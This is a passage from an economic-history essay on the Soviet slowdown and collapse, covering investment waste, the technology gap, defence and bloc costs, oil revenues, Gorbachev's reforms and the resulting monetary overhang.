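Economists can't settle the value of σ because different values fit the same growth figures exactly, each implying a different change in productivity. In 1980–85, capital grew by 6.3% a year, labour by 0.7% and output by 2.0%. If σ is 1, capital keeps its weight of 0.4, and the inputs should have raised output by 0.4 × 6.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 2.9% a year. Output grew by less than that, so productivity must have fallen by 0.9% a year. If σ is 0.4 and capital has grown eightfold relative to labour, the formula gives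 capital a weight of only about 0.03. The inputs should then have added 0.03 × 6.3 + 0.97 × 0.7 = 0.9% a year, so productivity must have risen by 1.1% a year.

Economists have to choose between them from the precise path of the slowdown, using fewer than forty annual observations in which capital per worker rose steadily. Small changes in method or data therefore change the results considerably. Saul's estimates of σ stay between 0.37 and 0.40 with CIA data but jump to 0.69 with output and labour figures from the Conference Board, an American research organisation. The capital figures are also doubtful. Some British specialists suspected that hidden inflation accounted for much of the reported growth in Soviet investment. If so, the country had added less machinery than its statistics showed, and both the fall in productivity and the glut of capital were smaller than they appeared.

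### Investment in the wrong places

Allen's main objection to a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) comes from Japan. In 1950 income per head was $1,873 in Japan and $2,834 in the Soviet Union. Over the next four decades both countries raised their investment rates to more than a third of output. By 1989 Japan had almost twice as much capital per head as the Soviet Union, so diminishing returns should have hurt Japan more. Yet its income per head was $17,757, against $7,078 in the Soviet Union. Estimates of σ for Japan and other advanced capitalist economies are about 1 or higher. Soviet engineers used much the same physical technology, so there is no obvious reason why machines should have replaced workers much less easily in the Soviet Union than in Japan.

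Allen concludes that the Soviet σ of 0.4 is an illusion. The statistical method assumes that firms choose the cheapest combination of capital and labour, so that the data reflect what the technology can do. If planners instead spend enormous sums on projects that produce almost nothing, capital rises while output stays flat. The method then produces a low estimate of σ even if well-chosen machines could have replaced workers quite easily.

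He traces the waste to two policy changes that began in the 1960s. The first was a shift from building new factories to refitting old ones. Eight new steel plants on open sites supplied five-eighths of the growth in steel output between 1960 and 1980, and they raised productivity as the new Japanese mills did. But by the 1970s, 80% of investment in iron and steel was going into existing works, many of them small, cramped and obsolete. Soviet studies found that adding capacity at existing works cost 55% more than adding it on a new site. This investment didn't save labour either. Plants in the Russian republic that received it in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18%. Across the industry, capital grew by 55% and employment by 9% between 1975 and 1985, but output grew by only 10%.

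The planners also invested heavily in Siberia, because the accessible mines and oil fields in the European part of the country were running down and the government wanted to remain self-sufficient. Between 1975 and 1985, the coal industry's capital stock grew by 62% and its output by 4%. Iron miners had to move 5 tonnes of rock for each tonne of usable ore in 1977, and 8 tonnes in 1982. Energy's share of industrial investment rose from 28% to 39% in the decade after 1975. Japan had few minerals of its own and bought them wherever they were cheapest.

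The Soviet Union could have saved energy instead. In 1980 it used 0.95 tonnes of oil equivalent per $1,000 of output, almost twice the OECD average and well above Canada's 0.74 in a similar climate. But most factories, farms and homes had no meters, and building an industry to make them would have taken too long for politicians who wanted immediate results.

The differences between industries support Allen's explanation. In electricity generation, where refitting took a smaller share of investment and there were no mines to exhaust, productivity rose by 8% between 1975 and 1985. It fell by 12% in iron and steel, 21% in oil and 24% in coal. Neither a general shortage of workers nor a general failure to innovate would by itself produce such large differences.

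Allen's explanation is weaker for the earlier years, because Beare's corrected estimates show productivity growth halving between the 1950s and the 1960s, before most of this waste. Allen also argues against blaming managers' incentives, on the grounds that the plans were carried out and made no sense. But his own account of the steel industry suggests that incentives mattered too. Planners had no reliable way to judge how many workers a refitted plant needed, and managers used the refits to hoard labour and equipment to help meet future output targets. This looks like a failure of the planning system as well as a bad decision by the leadership.

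A more recent study, Kukić's *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth* (2023), fits Allen's account fairly well. It measures separately how efficiently the Soviet economy used labour and capital. Labour efficiency rose for most of the period and moved closer to the American level. Falling capital efficiency was the main cause of the slowdown, and the problem was in buildings and other structures rather than machinery. Kukić's hypothesis is that planners started more projects than they had workers to complete, leaving a large stock of unfinished buildings that counted as capital but produced nothing. If he is right, the labour shortage and the bad investment made each other worse, which would help explain why economists have found them so hard to separate.

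## The technology gap and the cost of the bloc, 1970–1985

The growth figures understate how far the Soviet Union fell behind in electronics. Over the same years, its government increased spending on its armed forces and its allies. Soviet officers and officials were worried about both problems before Gorbachev took office.

### Why managers avoided new products

The Soviet Union could innovate when its leaders made something a priority, as it did with hydrogen bombs and the first satellite. But Leonid Brezhnev complained that ordinary factories avoided innovation "as the devil shies away from incense".

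In 1976 the American economist Joseph Berliner explained why, in work that Allen summarises. Most research took place in separate institutes, which chose their own projects or took them from higher authorities, so many of their designs were unfinished or of little use to a factory. Pricing rules tended to give the benefit of a better product to the customer. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and switching to a new product temporarily cut output.

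Suppose a plant makes 1,000 pumps a month and has an annual target of 12,000. A new production line would raise output to 1,200 a month, but installing it stops work for three months. The plant makes 10,800 pumps that year, and the manager loses the bonus. The next year it makes 14,400, but the planners know the new line's capacity and have raised the target to 14,400, so the manager has gained nothing to make up for the lost bonus. A private owner would have made up the 1,200 lost pumps by the middle of the second year and kept the extra profit after that.

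Putting research staff inside the factories did not solve the problem, because managers could move them to current production. Glavneftemash, which made two-thirds of Soviet oilfield equipment, switched its research facilities to production when Brezhnev's government demanded more drilling rigs.

### Copying IBM

Under these rules, engineers could still improve an established process such as cement-making. Computers were harder to improve, because a new computer needed new components from many suppliers at once.

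By 1972 the Soviet Union was the world's third-largest producer of computers, but it made only about 1,300 a year. Japan made about 3,000, and American output was above 20,000. These figures come from *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), a secret study by the CIA's Office of Economic Research. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most common Soviet machine for data processing, ran for an average of 20 hours before breaking down, while American machines could run for several hundred. Soviet computers generally could not run each other's programs, so users had to write much of their own software.

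By late 1967 Soviet officials had decided to build Ryad, a family of compatible computers copied from the IBM 360 series of 1964. Some Soviet specialists thought this degrading. But a proven design would save years of development, and IBM-compatible machines could run the many programs already written for IBM computers.

The planners wanted Ryad computers in series production by 1970. By August 1973 the programme was at least three years late, and only the smaller models had reached limited production or customer testing. The Office of Economic Research inferred that Moscow had hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 a year by 1975, but expected it to make only a few hundred.

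Having a copied design did not mean a factory could make the parts in quantity. When the programme began, Soviet industry was not mass-producing integrated circuits, the chips on which the IBM design depended, and its magnetic disc storage was at an early stage. Factories also had the usual reasons to keep making the old product. The Minsk computer plant delayed full production of Ryads while it kept building Minsk-32s. Its customers had little reason to complain, since a small Ryad had about the same computing power as a Minsk-32 and cost nearly twice as much. Soviet sources said that 300,000 people across the bloc worked on the programme, while the entire American computer industry employed 172,000.

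IBM also replaced the 360 with a new series in 1970. Time reported later in the decade that the most advanced computers in general use in the Soviet Union were still close copies of the 360, which dated from 1964. Some Soviet computer scientists later blamed the decision to copy IBM for ending promising Soviet designs. Copying may have led to a loss of design skill, but original Soviet machines would have needed the same missing chips.

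### A computer network for the planners

Other Soviet scientists hoped computers could rescue economic planning. In 1961 a group of them proposed a national network of computer centres that would process economic information and suggest improvements. Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that Colonel Anatoly Kitov wanted to put such a network in military centres, which would work on economic problems in peacetime. The armed forces refused to mix military and civilian work.

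The most ambitious version was the All-State Automated System (OGAS, from its Russian initials). Its designer, Viktor Glushkov, presented it to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, on 1 October 1970. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes a system that would keep state plans instead of market prices but use computer models to adjust the plans much faster. Glushkov also considered replacing cash with electronic money. Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were absent from the meeting. The Politburo neither approved the plan nor fully rejected it, according to Danny Reviews' review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, Benjamin Peters's history of the project.

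The United States had switched on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1969. Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* that the two countries reversed the usual Cold War stereotypes. ARPANET grew out of state subsidies and collaboration, while competition among self-interested institutions held the Soviet projects back. Economic agencies feared that a common system would reduce their influence. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* puts most of the blame on the Ministry of Defence, which used a different specialised computer to control each type of weapon and had no interest in making them compatible.

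OGAS probably would not have saved the command economy even with full funding. The Soviet Union had about 8,500 computers in the early 1970s, most of them unreliable and unable to share programs. The network would also have relied on managers' reports, and processing these faster would not have made the managers more honest.

### What the chip gap meant for the armed forces

The gap grew as computers got smaller. According to Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers in 1987 and the United States produced 8,668,000, about 170 times as many.

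In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that new precision weapons were bringing conventional arms close to nuclear ones in effectiveness. Sensors and computers would let an opponent find and destroy tank columns far behind the front, so the Soviet advantage in tank numbers would matter much less.

The American journalist Leslie Gelb later described a conversation in which Ogarkov went further. Ogarkov said that modern military power rested on computers, and that American children played with them at home while some Soviet Defence Ministry offices had none. He thought the Soviet Union could not catch up without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution. Gelb published this only after the Cold War, so it is weaker evidence than the 1984 interview.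 But other officers had similar worries. General Makhmut Gareev recalled a plan to develop microelectronics as the country had developed nuclear weapons, by concentrating money and the best scientists on it.

Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the Soviet Union had made its last great effort of this kind in the 1950s, when its economy was growing fastest. By the 1980s, it had much less growth to pay for another. The old method was also poorly suited to making chips. A few closed laboratories and factories can supply a country with hydrogen bombs, even if each bomb is expensive. Making chips cheaply and reliably requires producing millions of them, which depends on good suppliers and a large civilian market.

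### Production without borders

Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that changes in the West made Soviet isolation more damaging. New technology had become so expensive and risky to develop that Western companies began to share the work through agreements with each other. A study they cite counted these agreements in information technology and biotechnology.

| Period | Agreements per year |
|---|---|
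| 1970–75 | 6.5 |
| 1976–79 | 26.5 |
| 1980–83 | 110.8 |
| 1984–87 | 271.3 |

By many estimates, more than 90% of such agreements in the 1980s were between firms in North America, Western Europe and Japan. Better transport and communications allowed a company to make each component wherever it was cheapest or best. Foreign investment spread the latest production methods among rich countries. These changes went furthest in industries such as computers, microelectronics, aerospace and telecommunications, which also supplied the armed forces.

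The Soviet Union had almost no part in this and had to make nearly everything within the bloc. The bloc was a poor substitute, as the Ryad computer programme showed. Moscow pressed five East European governments into the programme, but most already held licences to build Western-style computers that were incompatible with it, and none could supply what the Soviet Union most lacked.

Brooks and Wohlforth report that foreign patents granted to Soviet scientists fell by almost 11% between 1981 and 1985, even though research took a growing share of national income. The returns on research spending had been falling since the late 1970s. They think isolation explains why an old technological lag became urgent in the 1980s. It would also explain why Soviet leaders looked abroad for a remedy instead of cutting consumption to pay for more research at home, as their predecessors had done.

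The patent figures fit this argument but don't prove it, because moving scientists from civilian to secret military work would also reduce the number of patents. The Soviet Union was already far behind in computing in 1973, before most of the agreements in the table. Isolation probably widened a gap that the planning system had opened.

### Overstretch and the defence burden

The best-known account of what empires cost is the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). Kennedy argued that a great power needs wealth to support its armed forces, and armed forces to protect its wealth. If its economy starts to grow more slowly than its rivals', its leaders feel less secure and spend more on defence, which leaves less for investment and slows growth further. He called the result imperial overstretch, meaning that a power's commitments abroad cost more than its economy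 can sustain.

Most readers were interested in his warning to the United States, but he thought the Soviet Union was in trouble too. He wrote that nothing in the history of the Russian state suggested it would accept imperial decline gracefully, and that overextended multinational empires had generally held on until they lost a great-power war.

Western estimates of Soviet defence spending in the early 1980s mostly fall between 15% and 20% of output, compared with around 5–6% in the United States. The published Soviet defence budget covered only a small part of the real total, so analysts had to estimate the rest. The CIA counted weapons and troops, worked out what they would cost and converted the result into roubles. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the defence share, from 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost more roubles than it had assumed.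 The revision meant that the Soviet defence industry was less efficient than the CIA had thought, not that the armed forces were larger.

Later estimates differ for similar reasons. Brooks and Wohlforth cite a CIA figure of 15% for 1980 and a figure of about 20% from the economist Clifford Gaddy, who looked at the share of the workforce in the defence sector. Soviet planners set the prices of arms and the materials used to make them, so there is no single true percentage.

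Defence's share of output was rising on any of these measures. Allen gives the CIA's figures as 12% for 1966–70 and 16% for 1981–85. The share left for everything else therefore fell from 88% to 84% over about fifteen years, which slowed its growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is only about a tenth of the overall slowdown, so the rising defence share cannot have caused much of it by crowding out other spending.

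The level of defence spending was a heavier burden. Ofer puts consumption at 55% of Soviet output in 1980. If the government had cut defence from 16% of output to 6% and given the difference to consumers, consumption would have been about 18% higher.

Defence also took the people and equipment that civilian industry most needed. Gorbachev recalled that 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles spent on science went to military research and development. The number of inventions coming into use each year fell between the 1960s and 1985, and Allen cites evidence that most of the fall was in civilian industry. Even favoured civilian projects suffered. The gas industry needed 21,000 km of wide steel pipe for six new pipelines and had to import nearly all of it. The factory that made the industry's compressors never produced a reliable large model, and the most successful Soviet one used a converted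 jet engine.

Both the arms race and planners' wasteful investment held down productivity. The arms race probably did the economy more damage by taking scientists and engineers than by taking money.

### The Soviet answer to Reagan

Reagan expanded a military build-up begun under his predecessor. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. According to a popular account, the Soviet Union bankrupted itself trying to keep up.

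The spending estimates give this little support. Brooks and Wohlforth report that military spending grew slowly from the mid-1970s to about 1983, and in October 1982 Brezhnev lectured his commanders on the need to control costs. Defence took a rising share of output in the early and mid-1980s, but output was growing very slowly. The clearest increase came under Gorbachev, who wrote higher military spending into the plan for 1986–90. Brooks and Wohlforth think he expected faster economic growth to pay for it, although the timing would fit a response to Reagan. By the end of 1988 Gorbachev was announcing cuts.

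Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has studied the papers of Vitalii Katayev, a defence official in the Party's Central Committee. The papers show that the leadership approved a large package of missile-defence and space-weapons projects in 1985. The design bureaus already wanted many of these projects and could now present them as a response to Reagan. Soviet experts also concluded that decoys and other countermeasures could defeat an American shield for much less than the shield would cost.

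Reagan's programme probably mattered more for the spending that Gorbachev feared it would force on him later. In October 1986, a week before meeting Reagan in Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". He was arguing for concessions and had reason to make the situation sound bleak, but the defence burden was already high enough to make the fear reasonable.

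### What Eastern Europe cost

The Soviet Union sold its allies oil, gas and raw materials in exchange for machinery and consumer goods. In 1983 the American economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous argued that this trade hid a large subsidy. They compared its terms with what the Soviet Union could have got by selling its oil on the world market and buying better machinery there. They estimated the Soviet loss at tens of billions of dollars, most of it after 1973, and believed that Soviet leaders were knowingly paying for their allies' loyalty.

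Much of the subsidy came from a pricing rule. From the mid-1970s, the bloc based its oil price on the average world price over the previous five years. Suppose the world price has been $12 a barrel for years and jumps to $36. The allies still pay $12 that year and $16.80 the next, and they reach $36 only after five years. If the world price then falls to $15, they still pay $36 that year. The subsidy was therefore largest just after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, and was shrinking by the mid-1980s. The subsidy's size also depends on how much worse East European machinery was than Western machinery, which is hard to judge because the West bought so little of it.

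In a study also published in 1983, Charles Wolf and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, added loans, military aid and the costs of operations in the developing world. They found that the cost of the Soviet empire had risen steeply during the 1970s. By 1980 it was roughly 2–3% of Soviet output measured in dollars, and considerably more in roubles. Brooks and Wohlforth cite a similar estimate from the Soviet Central Committee, which thought that foreign aid alone took 2% of output at the beginning of the 1980s.

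Randall Stone disagreed with Marrese and Vanous about the motive for the subsidies. In *Satellites and Commissars* (1996), which drew on interviews with former trade negotiators, he argued that Soviet leaders had tried to reduce them and failed. Soviet negotiators had little to gain from getting a better deal or from checking whether the East Europeans kept their promises. The East European negotiators had more at stake and prepared more carefully, and they promised better goods and then delivered poor ones.

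The allies' weakness also protected them from Soviet pressure. When Moscow decided in 1981 to cut oil deliveries to East Germany from 19 to 17 million tonnes a year, the East German leader, Erich Honecker, asked Brezhnev whether two million tonnes of oil were worth destabilising his country. Moscow made the cut anyway, so it could sometimes get its way. But it was also lending heavily to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria at the time. In 1984 the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, publicly told the allies to meet their economic responsibilities, which suggests that private pressure had not worked.

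The subsidies were much smaller than the defence burden and cannot explain the slowdown in Soviet growth. But they used up oil that the Soviet Union could have sold for dollars, which became a serious loss when dollars ran short.

### Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan was a minor economic burden. In 1989 the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told parliament that it had cost about 5 billion roubles a year, or roughly 0.6% of output. Even if the true figure was twice as high, the war cost far less than ordinary peacetime defence.

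The war in Afghanistan probably owes its reputation for ruining the Soviet Union to its noneconomic effects. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died. More young men were already trying to avoid military service before the invasion. Brooks and Wohlforth cite a study in which the share attempting it rose from 27% in 1964–73 to 38% in 1974–78. The rate climbed further once the war began. The deaths hurt the government politically, but its economic position in 1985 would have been much the same without the war.

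### Oil and grain

Yegor Gaidar, the economist who led Russia's market reforms in 1992, argued in *Collapse of an Empire* (2007) that the decisive weakness was in foreign trade. Soviet farms could not feed the growing cities, and grain imports rose from about 2 million tonnes in 1970 to more than 40 million in the mid-1980s. Foreign farmers wanted hard currency (money that other countries would accept), but Soviet factories made little that the West would buy, so the government exported oil to earn it. New fields in Western Siberia came into production just as the world oil price rose more than tenfold between 1973 and 1980.

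Gaidar dated the Soviet collapse from 13 September 1985, when Saudi Arabia's oil minister announced that the kingdom would stop limiting its oil output to support the price of oil. The price fell by more than half within a year. Soviet oil was also becoming more expensive to extract, so the government could not easily make up the loss by pumping more.

Gaidar put the revenue lost to falling oil prices at about $20 billion a year, which looks high. Figures in Brooks and Wohlforth show Soviet hard-currency payments slightly in surplus in 1986 and only $2.3 billion in deficit in 1987. The deficit did not reach $11.8 billion until the first half of 1990. Either the loss was smaller than Gaidar thought, or the government covered much of it by cutting imports and selling other things. The fall in oil prices also cannot explain the long slowdown, because Soviet growth fell most sharply in the 1970s,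 when oil was making the country richer.

Cheap oil turned a slow decline into an urgent problem. The government could order more tanks from its own factories, but it needed hard currency to import grain because foreign sellers would not accept roubles. In Gaidar's account, it had three options: sell for dollars the oil it had been sending to Eastern Europe and risk the fall of the allied governments there, buy less grain and risk food shortages in the cities, or cut the defence industry and risk a conflict with the military and the towns that depended on defence work. The leadership put off the choice and borrowed from Western banks.

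## Gorbachev's economic and political reforms, 1985–1990

The Soviet economy was still growing when Gorbachev took over in March 1985, and it kept growing until 1989. It then shrank so fast that real incomes fell by a third in four years, according to Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*. The long slowdown can't explain this fall, because a country can live with growth of 1% or 2% a year for decades. Most explanations start from perestroika ("restructuring"), the programme of economic and political reform that Gorbachev hoped would make socialism work. Even after the failed coup of August 1991, he said he was convinced that socialism was correct, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution.

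### Acceleration and the anti-alcohol campaign, 1985–1986

Gorbachev's first economic slogan was "acceleration". The plan for 1986–90 called for a large increase in investment, above all in machine-building, where it was to be about 80% higher than in the previous five years. The new machines were meant to modernise the rest of industry. Soviet planners had tried adding capital before, and the country already lacked the workers to run its existing machines. The government also had to pay the builders long before the new plants produced anything. The historian Miller (2016) finds in *Looking Back a Quarter Century after the USSR’s Collapse* that acceleration had no positive economic effects and caused the first decisive rise in the money supply.

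The campaign against alcohol began in May 1985. The Politburo had been planning one before Gorbachev took office, because drinking was killing men in middle age and lowering productivity. The state cut vodka production, raised prices and shortened shop hours, and within about three years its alcohol sales had fallen by roughly half. Life expectancy for Russian men rose by about three years. But alcohol taxes had supplied more than a tenth of the state's revenue. People also began distilling their own alcohol, and bought so much sugar to make it that many cities had to ration sugar.

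*Gorbachev vs. Deng*, the economist Guriev's review of Miller's book on the reforms, cites an estimate that the anti-alcohol campaign added only about 1% of output to the deficit, though it is often blamed for wrecking the budget. The campaign also left households with money they would otherwise have spent on vodka, and the shops had little else to sell them.

### The enterprise and cooperative laws, 1987–1988

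The Law on State Enterprises, passed in mid-1987, took effect in January 1988. Gorbachev expected managers to waste less and produce what customers wanted once the ministries stopped giving them daily orders. An enterprise would use part of its output to fill "state orders" and sell the rest under its own contracts. It would cover its costs from its revenue and keep more of its profit, and its workers would elect the manager. The ministries had quietly undermined a similar reform in 1965, so this time Gorbachev took away much of their power.

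The law neither freed prices nor made bankruptcy a real threat. Suppose a clothing factory earns 1 rouble on a plain coat and 5 roubles on one with a fancy collar. It drops the plain coat and makes more profit without making more coats. No competitor steps in to make plain coats. The manager can pay out part of the profit as wages, and one who needs the workers' votes has trouble refusing. If the factory loses money, the state covers the loss.

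Soviet planners had already seen some warning of this. In 1976, according to the Hoover essay, they set easier targets to encourage managers to use resources more efficiently, but output growth fell and efficiency did not improve.

The 1988 Law on Cooperatives allowed what were in effect private businesses for the first time since the 1920s. They were supposed to provide goods and services that state industry neglected, and some did. Restaurants and repair shops opened in most cities. The number of people working in cooperatives grew from about 150,000 at the start of 1988 to nearly 5 million two years later.

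Many cooperatives were attached to state factories, and these helped to break the government's control over money. Until then an enterprise had held two kinds of rouble. It could use its bank balance only to pay other enterprises, while planners strictly limited the cash it drew for wages. Now a factory could pay a cooperative by bank transfer for some service, and the cooperative could draw the money out as cash and pay it to its members, who were sometimes the factory's own staff. Roubles that had never been able to reach the shops now did. (Some officials used the same route to take state assets for themselves.)

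### The Party's withdrawal and the elections of 1989

In September 1988 Gorbachev closed the industrial departments of the Party's Central Committee, which had supervised the ministries and factories branch by branch. He wanted to stop Party officials from obstructing reform. These officials had meddled, but factory directors had also relied on them to put pressure on suppliers who failed to deliver. By the end of 1989, surveys of officials and plant managers found that enterprises were making most decisions themselves. Enterprises still had no real wholesale market where they could find trading partners and agree on prices.

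In March 1989 Soviet citizens elected a new national legislature, the Congress of People's Deputies. A third of its 2,250 seats were reserved for the Party and other official organisations. For most of the rest, voters had a choice of candidates, and where there was only one they could cross out the name. The regional Party leader in Leningrad ran unopposed and lost because too many voters crossed out his name. Glasnost, the relaxation of censorship, had made it much easier to campaign against Party leaders.

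Gorbachev had told the Politburo that democracy "guarantees our chosen path", because it would move power away from officials who resisted reform. It did weaken those officials, but the central government depended on them to carry out its orders in the regions and had nobody to replace them. The new deputies also had an incentive to vote for higher pensions but not for higher bread prices.

### From deficit to empty shops

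Harrison's figures, partly drawn from the work of the economist Byung-Yeon Kim, show the money problem building up while output was still rising.

| Year | Deficit, % of state spending | Rise in average pay, % | Surplus money, % of money stock | Growth in output per head, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 16 | 0.0 |
| 1986 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 17 | 3.1 |
| 1987 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 19 | 0.3 |
| 1988 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 21 | 1.3 |
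| 1989 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 23 | 0.7 |

In 1989, 23% of the money stock was surplus money, or monetary overhang, which people held only because they couldn't find anything to buy with it. Shop prices would have had to rise by 30% to absorb it (1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.30). Pay rose by 26% between 1985 and 1989, while output per head rose by 5.5% (both compounded from the table's growth rates). Pay growth more than doubled in 1988, the first year of the enterprise law.

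The lost alcohol taxes and lower earnings from foreign trade together cost the budget about 3% of output. By 1990 the deficit was about 10% of output, so most of it had other causes. Guriev cites a study that attributes the rest to higher military spending, more public investment and lower taxes on enterprise profits. The government borrowed abroad and covered much of the remainder by creating money, which amounted to about 8% of output by the late 1980s. Miller puts the 1991 deficit at more than 30% of output, though he warns that the figure is contested.

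Food subsidies were a large part of the budget problem. The state paid farms more and more for meat and milk but hardly changed shop prices. Kim (2000) found that retail price subsidies grew from 4% of state spending in 1965 to 20% in the late 1980s. The CIA calculated that abolishing food subsidies alone would have balanced the budget. It thought Soviet leaders held back for fear of unrest like that in Poland, where higher food prices had repeatedly set off strikes. The Soviet Union had also seen such unrest itself in 1962, when the government raised meat and butter prices, workers in the southern city of Novocherkassk went on strike, and troops killed more than twenty people.

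When prices are fixed, extra money produces shortages. Suppose a shop has 100 pairs of boots at 50 roubles each, and its customers have 5,000 roubles to spend on them. All the boots sell, and nobody goes home without a pair. If the customers have 6,000 roubles the next year and the shop still has 100 pairs at the same price, 20 people leave with 50 roubles each and look for something else to buy. They may buy the last of the soap. The next person to find soap buys ten bars, because there may be none next week, and soon soap is scarce even if the factories are making as much as before.

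Kim found that enterprises made this worse by buying up consumer goods without permission. People spent working hours in queues and had less reason to earn more because the extra pay bought so little. Factories increasingly wanted payment in goods rather than roubles, so a firm with money but nothing to barter could not get supplies. In May 1990, Prime Minister Ryzhkov announced that bread prices would triple in July. Shoppers emptied the shops within days, and the legislature rejected the increase.

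### Harrison's model: effort under threat

Harrison doesn't think the fiscal problems are a full explanation, because output was still growing in 1989, after most of the surplus money had built up. He looks at why people in a command economy work at all. The basic difficulty, he argues in *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (2004), is that anyone given an order and the resources to carry it out is tempted to shirk or steal. The Soviet government dealt with this by checking output, rewarding those who delivered and threatening those who did not.

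The arrangement holds together only if the reward, r, is large enough for producers and small enough for the government. In its simplest form:

e − p < r < f + s − m

Here e is the effort hard work requires of the producer, p is the punishment for shirking, f is the extra output from hard work, s is the theft that monitoring prevents, and m is the cost of monitoring.

With invented values of e = 30, p = 25, f = 40, s = 5 and m = 20, any reward between 5 and 25 roubles works. If producers stop believing in the punishment, p is zero for them and they want more than 30 roubles. The government can't afford more than 25, so no reward works. Producers stop making an effort, and the government stops monitoring because it would cost 20 roubles to prevent 5 roubles of theft. Output collapses even though the factories and the workforce's skills are unchanged.

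The regime could try to make the threat believable again by punishing people, but Harrison argues that this had come to take too many resources. Sending an engineer to a labour camp wastes more than sending an untrained labourer did in the 1930s. Monitoring probably also took more effort, because products were more varied and harder to check. His evidence on monitoring is indirect. The share of public employees in administration stayed at about 2% for decades, but Party membership, which brought monitoring duties, rose from 3% of adults in the mid-1930s to 9% in the late 1980s.

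A government rarely has to carry out a threat that everyone believes, so nobody can be sure that it still would. In Harrison's account, the Soviet system by then relied on a reputation for brutality that it could no longer defend. That reputation was tested in July 1989, when several hundred thousand coal miners went on strike over pay, food and soap. Gorbachev's government negotiated and promised them most of what they wanted. Other workers and managers could see that disobedience was now safe and even profitable, and output began to fall the next year.

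The model explains the suddenness of the collapse better than the budget figures do. It also explains why the government could not simply reverse course, since people would have believed its threats only if it punished more harshly than before. But nobody measured how hard people were working, and other things went wrong at about the same time. The Party had stopped coordinating deliveries, and trade with Eastern Europe and between the Soviet republics was breaking down. Harrison plays down the loss of trade because output in the small republics that depended on it most did not clearly fall further than in Russia. That answers only part of the objection, since Russian factories had also lost the officials who found them supplies. The model also represents everyone from miners to ministers as a single producer, although a miner going on strike is quite different from a director selling his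 factory's output on the side.

### Lobbies or mistakes?

Miller blames the armed forces and their suppliers, the farm bosses and the energy industry for the failure to control spending. These groups dominated the Communist Party, so Gorbachev could not use the Party to cut their funding. In a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *Did Gorbachev Ever Have a Shot at Saving the USSR* (2017), Miller calls the military and its allies "the main reason the USSR had an uncontrollable budget deficit". According to Reviews in History's *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy*, he also argues that lobbies used perestroika as an excuse to spend more.

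There is good evidence that Gorbachev was afraid of the Soviet lobbies. The defence industry employed about 15 million people, and before 1985 he was not allowed to see the defence budget even as a member of the Politburo. He and the head of Gosplan agreed that cutting defence spending would get them dismissed. The farm lobby fought his plan to let individual farmers lease land. In 1986 he reminded a group of intellectuals that the Party apparatus had broken Khrushchev's neck. In Miller's view, he turned to elections because he had to weaken the lobbies before he could reform the economy, a problem that China's reformers faced to a much lesser degree.

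Guriev accepts much of this but points out that Miller's choice of these three lobbies rests on one page of an essay by a reform insider. That choice leaves out the central Party apparatus, the KGB (the security police) and the leaders of the republics. The Hoover essay also gives a rather different account, in which Gosplan and the other central agencies disliked the reform decrees but carried them out without protest. Both accounts may be true, because officials who would accept a reorganisation might still have fought budget cuts.

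The historian Vladislav Zubok puts much more of the blame on Gorbachev. In *Collapse* (2021), he argues that the Soviet economy was in trouble in 1985 but not doomed, and that Gorbachev's reforms destroyed the government's control over money and then its authority. Gorbachev let enterprises and cooperatives turn bank balances into cash while prices stayed fixed. He dismantled the Party's power during an economic crisis, and in 1990 he wavered between rival reform programmes until it was too late for either.

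Ignorance seems to have played a large part in these decisions. Gorbachev's economic advisers did not consider the growing deficit, according to the Hoover essay. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, gave Gorbachev informal seminars in economics. The speaker of the Russian parliament, a professor of economics, believed it was an "iron law" that more money led to more production.

The table fits Zubok's account of how the trouble began. The deficit's two big jumps came in 1986 and 1988, after the investment drive and the enterprise law, both of which Gorbachev had chosen. Miller concedes that the anti-alcohol campaign was a mistake and that Gorbachev might have resisted some of the investment. Miller is more convincing on why the deficit was so hard to close afterwards, when closing it meant taking money from people who could remove Gorbachev. But the lobbies were not the only obstacle.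 In 1986 a 20% rise in shop prices would have absorbed the surplus money, and the farm bosses had no obvious reason to object to higher food prices. The rise would not have stopped new deficits, but the Party could still enforce an unpopular decision then, a power it had lost by 1990.

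## Loss of belief and the end of censorship, 1968–1991

By 1990 the Party had also lost much of its claim to be obeyed. That claim rested on Marxism-Leninism, which held that history was moving towards communism and that the Party knew the way. Kennan thought in the 1940s that most Soviet people no longer believed this. Many educated Party members believed it for another twenty years, and they often traced their loss of belief to the same event.

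### Prague, 1968

In the spring of 1968 the Czechoslovak communist leader, Alexander Dubček, abolished censorship and promised "socialism with a human face". Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded in August. For reform-minded Soviet communists, the invasion was worse than the crushing of an anti-communist revolt, because Dubček was trying to reform socialism through a ruling communist party, as they hoped to do. In Moscow, Brezhnev's government let the economic reform of 1965 lapse, and talk of further reform became risky.

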